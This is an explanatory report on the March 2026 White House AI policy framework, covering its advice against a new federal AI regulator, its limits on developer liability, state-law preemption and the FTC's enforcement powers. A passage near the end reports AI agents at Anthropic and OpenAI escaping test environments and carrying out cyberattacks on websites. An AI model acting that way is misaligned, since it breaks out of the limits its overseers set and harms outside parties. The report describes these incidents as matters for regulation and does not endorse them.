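# No new AI regulator and limited developer liability in the March 2026 White House AI framework

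## What did the framework recommend about regulators and liability, and does it bind anyone?

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a list of recommendations to Congress for new federal law, which the Trump administration released on 20 March 2026. It has three pages, excluding the title page, and a little over thirty bullet points (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). Its seven parts cover children, communities and data centers, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and the displacement of state AI laws.

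Three of the framework's bullet points, each in a different part, concern regulators and liability. The White House advises Congress not to set up a new AI regulator and to keep "open-ended liability" out of child-safety law. It also proposes barring states from penalizing AI developers for unlawful things that other people do with their models.

The framework does not bind anyone. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes it as a non-binding list of recommendations that contains no directives even for the executive branch. The law firm ZwillGen, in *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), calls it a congressional "ask". Its release on 20 March did not change the powers that federal agencies, state attorneys general and judges have over AI, and those powers will stay the same until Congress changes them by statute.

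The White House's press release of the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), gives little detail on these three points. It lists six objectives, mentions the override of state law only in a closing passage about a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, and does not mention a new regulator or liability. It also says the administration hopes to turn the framework into "legislation that the President can sign". The president's real leverage is his power to veto a bill that departs too far from his advice.

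### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump commissioned the recommendations on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Section 8, he directed his special advisor on AI and cryptocurrency and his assistant for science and technology to draft a proposal for a uniform federal policy that would override conflicting state AI laws.

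Congress had already declined more than once to block state AI regulation. In the summer of 2025, it came close to imposing a ten-year ban, but the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the provision from a budget bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. House Republicans then tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill.

A president cannot make up for such a defeat with an executive order, which instructs executive branch officials but does not repeal state laws. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote in a post quoted by Government Technology that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action." Most of the December order therefore relies on powers that the executive branch already has. Trump told the Attorney General to form a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce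 Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also gave tasks to two traditionally independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Of the tasks due by 11 March 2026, only the Justice Department's task force was ready in time, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

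Section 8 also barred the two officials from proposing to override otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Nobody can enforce those limits in court, because section 9 says the order creates no rights that a party could assert against the government. The wording of the exceptions for state law gives reason to doubt whether the officials kept to the limit on child safety.

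### The clause on a new regulator

In Part V, on innovation, the White House advises Congress against creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends that Congress support AI applications in particular sectors through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and "industry-led standards".

A rulemaking body is an agency that Congress has empowered to issue binding regulations, a power no agency has on its own. Congress passes a statute that sets up a program and authorizes an agency to work out the details, usually because the agency has technical knowledge that legislators lack. The resulting regulations can bind people just as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that an agency that adopts such rules "stands in the place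 of Congress and makes law."

The procedure is slow by design. By default, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish its proposed rule and the legal authority for it, then take public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and review them. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its purpose and replies to the comments, and the rule usually can't take effect for at least another 30 days. During this process, an office within the president's budget office checks that significant rules fit the president's policies. People harmed by a rule can sue, and judges can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, skipped a required step or exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Congress can also overturn a rule or refuse to fund it.

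Only Congress could create the body that the White House opposes, and Congress remains free to do so. The clause is also narrower than some summaries suggest. It doesn't rule out an office that tests AI models or helps write voluntary standards, because such an office issues no binding regulations. It also doesn't rule out new powers for an existing agency. In Part I, the White House recommends new legal duties for AI services that minors are likely to use. These services would have to verify ages in a "commercially reasonable" way and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework doesn't specify who would enforce those duties.

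The second half of the clause, however, uses the verb "support" rather than "oversee", and Kraus infers that Congress should generally refrain from regulating AI unless the burden on industry is minimal. Kraus also observes that sector regulators look at finished applications. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine a diagnostic tool, for example, but no sector regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model underneath. If Congress relied on such agencies alone, federal rules would largely not cover model development.

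The framework does not name any regulator, including the FTC, which polices unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) mention the FDA and the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but that is their own view of what this clause would mean for health care. In section 7 of the December order, Trump told the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, and on when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC issued a draft on 1 July 2026, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports, and the agency says the draft stems from the order (FTC, 2026).

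### Two clauses on liability

Regulation and liability are different ways of getting companies to take care. Regulation imposes a duty before any harm occurs, and a company that neglects it breaks the law even if nobody has been hurt. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the defendant must pay. The prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to be careful.

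Regulation and liability can both apply to the same danger, such as a chatbot whose replies push a teenager toward self-harm. A statute of the kind the White House recommends in Part I would have required protective features before the teenager opened the app. A negligence suit, in which the family argues that the company failed to take reasonable care, starts only after the injury and doesn't need a statute about AI. Families have already brought such suits against chatbot developers.

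State legislatures have used both regulation and liability. California's Senate Bill 53, in Kraus's account, is mostly regulation. It requires large AI companies to publish a plan for managing the risks of their models, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to a state office. Another California law, from 2025, deals only with liability. It stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Colorado's AI Act, which had yet to take effect when Kraus wrote in April 2026, combines the two. Businesses that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing must carry out annual impact assessments. Developers owe consumers a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable discrimination.

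In the first of the framework's two liability clauses, the sixth bullet point of Part I (on children), the White House advises Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. The clause is about how Congress should write federal child-safety law, and it covers both the standards companies must meet beforehand and the lawsuits they may face later. The White House does not define "open-ended". Kraus finds the clause itself rather ambiguous and open-ended, since opponents could use it against a great many child-safety proposals.

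The second clause, at the very end of the document in Part VII, is that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." This too is formally a recommendation to Congress, and it would restrain the states only if Congress wrote it into a statute. It is not specific to children. The third party could be a scammer who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, or a deployer, meaning a business that builds the model into its own product. Crossan and colleagues note that "third party" may cover both deployers and consumers.

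Summaries tend to merge the two clauses. In the highlights of their alert, Crossan and colleagues write that the framework cautions against "vague standards, open‑ended liability and fragmented state regulation". The same sentence lists child safety as a separate priority, and they tie the caution on liability to it only later in the alert. Someone who read only the highlights would think the White House had issued a general warning against liability for AI companies. The framework contains only a caution about liability in one area of federal law and a proposed limit on state power in one type of case.

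The second clause is also broader in paraphrase than in the original. The law firm Freshfields describes it as a ban on "imposing liability on AI developers for third-party misuse". But the White House wrote "penalize", which might mean fines alone or might include compensation to victims. It also wrote "unlawful conduct", which is narrower than misuse, since people can do a good deal of damage with a model without breaking a law. How a statute defined these terms would greatly affect how much it protected developers.

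The clause doesn't address federal liability, so Congress could in principle bar the states from penalizing developers and create a federal penalty instead. CSET notes that the framework leaves this open, but suspects the administration would rather Congress ban the state measures without replacing them, given its stated preference for light regulation.

### Preemption, and the state laws that would survive it

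Part VII relies on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two main types. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when judges infer the displacement from the structure and purpose of federal law, either because federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because a state law conflicts with them. A state law conflicts with federal law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

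Supporters of preemption usually cite the value of a single national rule and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters. On liability, they also argue that state common law, the rules judges develop case by case, deters harmful conduct and compensates victims where regulators have left gaps.

In Part VII, the White House recommends express preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It then names three things states should not do. They should not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security. They should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The third item is the clause on penalizing developers. ZwillGen considers this "unusually assertive preemption" because Congress would be moving a large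 share of policymaking from the states to the federal government, whereas a more ordinary statute would set a minimum standard for one product or one reporting format.

Part VII also recommends that Congress leave some state laws in place. These include zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes and rules for a state's own use of AI, for instance in policing or public schools. The exception most relevant to liability would preserve the states' "traditional police powers" to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users. Police powers are a state's general authority to govern for health, safety and welfare. The White House says the exception includes "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers."

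A law of general applicability applies to everyone and does not single out AI. A fraud statute, for example, covers a swindler whether he uses a chatbot or a telephone. *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an essay hostile to the framework from the legal forum Just Security, accepts that traditional negligence, product liability and anti-discrimination laws would survive, as long as a state does not amend them to give AI special treatment. Developers would therefore remain under general state law, subject to the separate clause on third parties. The White House does not explain which provision prevails when a state uses an ordinary fraud statute against a developer whose customer committed the fraud.

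The boundary is harder to find in other cases. Some states require employers who use automated hiring tools to audit them for bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit requirement applies only to those who use the software. Just Security points out that the framework gives no instruction on whether the ban or the audit requirement determines if such a law is generally applicable. The phrase also has no track record in preemption statutes. It probably comes from constitutional law on religious freedom, where courts ask whether a law targets religious practice, and judges would have to work out what it means for AI. Courts already use "undue burden" when they weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but the White House version leaves out the local benefits.

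Which state child-safety laws survive may depend heavily on the phrase "generally applicable". In Part I, the White House asks Congress not to preempt the states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) omits the qualifier, summarizing this as advice against preempting state laws that protect children. Kraus sees a plausible reading on which a state could still enforce its general child-protection laws against an AI company, but a law written specifically for chatbots and children would be open to preemption. That reading would fit poorly with the December order, in which Trump protected state *AI* laws on child safety. The words "particular laws to protect children" in Part VII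 allow another reading that would protect more state laws, and the text does not make clear which is correct.

Even clear drafting might not settle the matter. If enacted, these exceptions would be a savings clause, a provision that shields certain state laws from preemption. Judges have to interpret such clauses, and they can find that a federal statute implicitly preempts state laws its express preemption clause doesn't cover. The Congressional Research Service cites *Geier v. American Honda*, a 2000 Supreme Court decision in which federal car-safety regulation blocked state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. A presumption against preemption sometimes helps states in areas they have traditionally governed, but the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it still holds for express preemption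 clauses.

### What a recommendation can do

The framework has no legal force, but people can still use it to lobby legislatures. ZwillGen expects committees to draft bills around it and trade groups to cite it as the administration's official position. Kraus reports that by 10 April, three weeks after the release, the technology trade association NetChoice had cited the framework's caution about open-ended liability in arguing against an AI bill in Tennessee. The White House had addressed that caution to Congress, about federal law, rather than to state legislatures.

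House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, supported the framework early on, and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, conceded that it identified "key areas to address". *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. In early December a single federal standard was still only a possibility. Smith and two co-authors (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the November midterm elections could still lead to one, but it would be written by the Congress that begins in January, in which Democrats have majorities in both chambers.

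## Why does the White House oppose a new federal AI regulator?

The framework advises against creating a new rulemaking body but gives hardly any argument for this, apart from a general line in Part V about "removing barriers to innovation". Three men have made most of the arguments, in hearings, speeches and interviews. The December order assigned the drafting to the director of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, and to Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then David Sacks. Sacks left that post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. The third man, Sriram Krishnan, was another White House AI adviser.

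Much of the White House's case against a new AI regulator is an argument against requiring companies to get government approval before they release a model. That is only one of the powers a regulator might have, and the case is much weaker against a regulator without it.

### Proposals for a federal AI agency since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license companies to build AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that the government should regulate particular uses of AI instead, an approach close to what the White House now recommends. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a blueprint for an independent body that would license developers of advanced models.

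Two 2023 Senate bills had a wider scope. Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a commission for digital platforms, including AI, and Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed one that would license the largest technology platforms. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the Blumenthal–Hawley blueprint never became law.

By then Altman was moving the other way, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He has since moved partway back. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 he and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued that AI labs should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

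### Sector expertise and duplication

Kratsios defended the sector agencies before a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. According to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* (2026), he rejected "one-size-fits-all" regulation and said that companies developing AI diagnostics should keep answering to the FDA, and drone makers to the Federal Aviation Administration. The FDA's staff already know how to judge clinical evidence, while a new AI agency would have to hire people who can do the same.

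Sacks adds that a new agency would duplicate what already exists. IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports that, at a G20 session on 1 September 2026, he listed laws that already apply to AI, covering fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright and non-consensual imagery. He said governments should build on those laws and on the agencies they already have.

For finished products, both points seem right. A second federal review of a diagnostic tool would add cost and probably not much safety. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The same model may advise a patient, draft a contract and write software. If a flaw affects all three uses, each agency would have to find it separately and could act only within its own sector. The laws on Sacks's list also don't specify what a developer should check before training a model.

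In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue, contrary to Sacks, that Congress should establish a new expert agency. They compare regulation to software, where programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that make a product quick to ship but hard to extend. Governments build up a similar debt, they argue, when they stretch laws written for other industries to fit a new technology. They say Congress never dealt with the problems of the markets AI depends on, such as data brokers, cloud computing and search, so existing law is a poor basis for regulating AI.

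Kratsios's argument also depends on the agencies having the expertise. At the January hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal center for testing AI models, had lost 400 employees in 2025. Kratsios replied that he was unfamiliar with those cuts. In Part II of the framework, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand frontier models, which suggests that they may not have it yet. Few people can evaluate such models, and a dozen agencies that each need some of them would compete with one another and with the labs. That is a good reason to pool these experts, which a shared testing center could do without issuing rules.

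Agencies can also disagree. Kratsios opposes state AI laws partly because small developers can't keep up with requirements that vary from state to state. Several federal agencies with their own rules for the same model could create the same problem for them. The president's budget office would catch some conflicts when it reviews significant rules, but it would reconcile them one at a time.

The gap in oversight is widest before a product exists. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) observe in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the White House pays attention to people misusing AI but does not deal in detail with AI that acts under little human control. A developer can create that risk without selling anything. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased models at the AI company Anthropic found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption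 standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. An agency with authority only over products such as medical devices or aircraft would have had no reason to examine those models.

### Slow rules and slow approvals

At the G20, Sacks said that the one approach the United States would oppose was an "FDA for AI". He said new medicines and aircraft can wait years for approval, whereas AI companies release new models every two months. An agency that had to approve them would become a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have navigated such a process. He would rather governments wait to regulate products until the products have succeeded and their effects are better understood.

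Krishnan, who was about to leave the White House, made the same argument to the Financial Times in July 2026. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his view that companies would need lawyers to get a model past a central agency, which he compared to "sand in the gears".

This is a serious objection to approval before release. If a company launches a model every two months, a six-month review would leave the approved model three releases behind. But a regulator can do many of its tasks without making companies wait. It can require them to publish safety plans, report incidents or admit auditors while their models stay on sale. Sacks seems to accept this, since he told the same session that governments could consider further transparency requirements, disclosures and audits. Somebody would have to write and update those requirements.

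Congress may not update rules faster than an agency would. An agency may need months or years to finish a rule, but changing a number in a statute requires a vote of both chambers. Sacks himself criticized such a number in October 2026, when a draft bill proposed to treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he feared the bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. One way to prevent this would be to let a regulator raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. On this point, concern about outdated rules is a reason to delegate to an agency.

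In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that governments are slow and concludes that they therefore need to start sooner. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Sacks's advice to wait for the effects of a product works best when harm builds up gradually and companies can undo it, which is not true of a biological weapon. How much this weakens his argument depends on how likely such disasters are, and the two men disagree about that. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that Sacks said in September the fears were "becoming a panic".

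Companies have faced delays even without a regulator. PYMNTS notes that a few weeks before Krishnan's interview, the government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and held up an OpenAI launch. The Institute for Law & AI objects that officials who lack a suitable statute resort to powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and that the affected company gets no due process. A regulator under the Administrative Procedure Act would at least have to give reasons that a court could review.

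### The capture dispute of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks the industry must slow down enough to manage the risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would contain:

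- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Frontier models would undergo mandatory testing by "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
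- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help to develop the next.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei adds that any decision to block a model should follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary judgments in secret. His outline doesn't require a new agency, because existing ones could run or license the tests.

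VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it was supposed to restrain. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, especially when a lab sells a single family of models, but they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. If an evaluation cost $10 million, for example, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Such rules can protect large companies from competition even when everyone involved means well.

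The objection about costs depends on who would have to pay them. Amodei's principles are for frontier companies, so start-ups would pay nothing if Congress exempted everyone else. Sacks came close to conceding this in October, when he wrote that some ideas in the draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His dispute with Anthropic over costs is therefore largely about which companies the rules should cover and who may change that. Penalties can also scale with company size. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal tied civil penalties to a company's global revenue.

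VandeHei and Allen point out, however, that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. The more of these models Congress exempts to protect small companies, the more risk a narrow law leaves unaddressed.

Companies can also capture a regulator by influencing it, and exempting small companies doesn't prevent that. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee a handful of companies that know far more about their models than it does. It would rely on them for information and probably for recruits. Outside testers may be just as close to the labs. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks questioned the independence of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

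Not everyone who shares this suspicion opposes a regulator. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

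If industry influence is the worry, the framework's own alternative looks worse than a public regulator. The industry helps write industry-led standards, and companies can lobby an old agency as easily as a new one. Product liability, which Sacks recommended in September along with market pressure, is a better alternative because judges and juries have no continuing relationship with AI companies and are hard to capture. Sacks also accused the labs in September of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November outline rules that out. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that compliance should not protect companies from liability and that the country needs both regulation and liability.

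So the capture argument counts heavily against licensing that covers small developers and testing by organizations that depend on the labs. It is a much weaker argument against a publicly funded regulator with authority over a few very large companies, as long as the regulator's rules don't limit lawsuits.

### The race with China

In June 2026 Sacks warned that overregulation could erase the United States' six-to-nine-month lead over China, as Moriarty reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). A duty to publish a safety plan would hardly affect that lead, but Amodei's waiting period might. If all of it were lost time, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a fifth and a half of the lead, and each large advance would bring another wait. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in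 the meantime.

Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Stanton, he proposes slowing China as well, through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on remote access to data centers, better security for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is hard to say whether these measures would make up for the time lost to the waits. But the speed limits would cause the same delay whether a new agency or an existing one enforced them.

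### What the clause leaves open

The clause does not quite match the arguments for it. Sacks and Krishnan object to requiring approval before release, but the clause would rule out any new body that writes regulations, even one that could only prescribe the form of an incident report. The clause would also allow Congress to give an existing department the power to block frontier models, which would create the approval system that Sacks told the G20 would be a disaster.

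The RAISE Act, which New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, created an Office of AI Transparency within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* contrasts the office with the White House's advice and says its task is to regulate how large developers deploy frontier models. The state thus has officials who work only on AI without a separate agency, and covering only large developers removes much of the objection about fixed costs. But bank examiners have no particular knowledge of frontier models, so the office still has to find people who do. If Congress copied the design by putting an office with rulemaking power inside, for example, the Commerce Department, it would be unclear whether that office counted as a "new federal rulemaking body", because the White House does not define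 the phrase.

The kind of testing center that the clause would allow already exists at NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed strengthening it into the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The paper warns that the obligations OpenAI lists must be met in sequence and have prerequisites that the company does not state. Such a center could pool scarce experts and test models before release, but it could not order a developer to fix the problems it found. A later administration could also close the center, because no statute requires it. Kratsios praised NIST's work on standards in January but did not say that Congress should write the center into law.

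Private bodies are the remaining option. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary US standards, highlighted the words "industry-led standards" on the day of the release in *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Voluntary standards are binding only if a statute, a contract or a court gives them force. A self-regulatory organization, which the industry funds and the government supervises, could enforce its rules against its members and might still fall outside the clause, depending on whether Congress made it a federal body. It would also be more exposed than most public agencies to influence from large AI companies, because those companies would fund it.

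## What can existing agencies such as the FTC do about AI, and what can they not reach?

If Congress follows the White House's advice, federal oversight of AI will depend on existing agencies. They can do a good deal about AI products and what companies tell the public, but they have little authority over how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. No company needs their approval to release a general-purpose model. The FTC comes closest to covering the whole industry, because the main law it enforces applies to most businesses.

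### How the FTC brings a case

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A memo by the FTC (2025) on its enforcement powers sets out separate tests for "unfair" and "deceptive". A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The claim must also be material, which in practice means likely to affect what the consumer does. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

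Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC only has to compare a company's claims with the facts. For example, it brought a deception case against Workado, a small company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general text, because its developers had tuned it for academic writing.

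The FTC can gather evidence by issuing a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. Journalists usually call these demands subpoenas, although the FTC's consumer protection staff can't use subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If it still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company risks contempt penalties only if it defies the court's order.

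When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company can contest it before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. Most companies settle instead. In a consent order, the company accepts binding conditions without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before it decides whether to make the order final.

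Workado settled in April 2025, and its order became final that August. The order requires the company to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, notify customers and file compliance reports, but it imposed no fine.

The FTC generally can't obtain a fine for a first violation of Section 5. The two main exceptions are when a company knowingly breaks an FTC trade regulation rule, and when it knowingly does something the FTC has already found unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. Once a company is under a final order, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088, at the 2025 rate, for each breach of that order.

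Neither exception helps the FTC much with AI. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, told the FTC that none of the agency's AI consumer protection cases appears to have produced a decision on the merits, whether from a court, the commissioners or an administrative law judge. A settlement with one company doesn't expose others to penalties, so each new AI company can effectively commit a first offense without facing these penalties.

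The FTC also has difficulty recovering consumers' money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot get refunds through the provision it uses to seek injunctions. Unless the company violated a rule, the FTC must first finish its administrative case and any appeals, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the main consequences of a first case are therefore legal fees, bad publicity and the order itself. The order can matter a great deal, because FTC orders commonly last 20 years and each breach can lead to a fine.

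The FTC could fill the gap on first offenses by writing rules, but Congress made that harder in 1975. A rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act must define the banned practice specifically, and the FTC must have reason to believe the practice is "prevalent" before it proposes the rule. It must also offer hearings at which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. This process works better for a deceptive tactic used by hundreds of car dealers than for frontier AI, where only a few companies create the risk and the worst harms haven't happened. For some subjects, such as children's online privacy, Congress has let the FTC use ordinary rulemaking procedures instead.

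The agency's current leadership also takes a narrow view of a developer's responsibility for what its users do. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate detailed fake customer reviews, of supplying the means to deceive. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from selling such a service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The White House later recommended that Congress similarly limit states' power to hold developers responsible for third parties' unlawful conduct.

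### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest test of these powers began in the summer of 2026. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Cunningham, 2026, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. FTC investigations are generally non-public, but the agency's policies allow it to identify one when the public interest warrants it.

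The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. A spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

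OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) found no statement from Anthropic in the early reports.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received such demands, though the FTC did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned in its share filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

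The list of documents suggests a deception case. The FTC can compare a company's marketing with its incident records to check whether the company described its safeguards honestly. If OpenAI or Anthropic told customers that a safeguard was in place when it wasn't, the FTC could act without any law about AI.

An unfairness case over the cyberattacks would be harder. Curi reports that unreleased models hacked websites, so the people affected may never have used the developer's products. They could hardly have avoided the harm, which helps the FTC, but the agency would also have to show that the attacks caused or were likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The FTC might still be able to act over attacks on foreign websites, since Section 5 covers foreign commerce when material conduct takes place in the United States. It could also draw on its data-security cases, in which it has treated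 careless protection of customers' information as unfair. But if a near miss inside a company injured nobody and the company had made no false claims, it would be hard to show either unfairness or deception.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, the evaluator whose independence Sacks questioned in September. METR is a nonprofit, and the FTC Act defines a corporation as an organization that does business for its own profit or that of its members. The FTC may therefore struggle to bring a Section 5 case against METR itself, though it can demand evidence from METR about the labs. This limit matters if outside testers are going to do much of the checking of frontier models.

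### The draft statement on accuracy

In December 2025, President Trump requested a policy statement from the FTC on state laws that require changes to AI outputs, not on safety incidents. His order told the FTC to consult Sacks on the statement, according to IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes that the order allowed 90 days, but the FTC took more than 200 days to issue its draft.

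The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed. The commissioners had approved the draft 2–0. The commission has five seats, but Trump had dismissed both Democratic members in March 2025.

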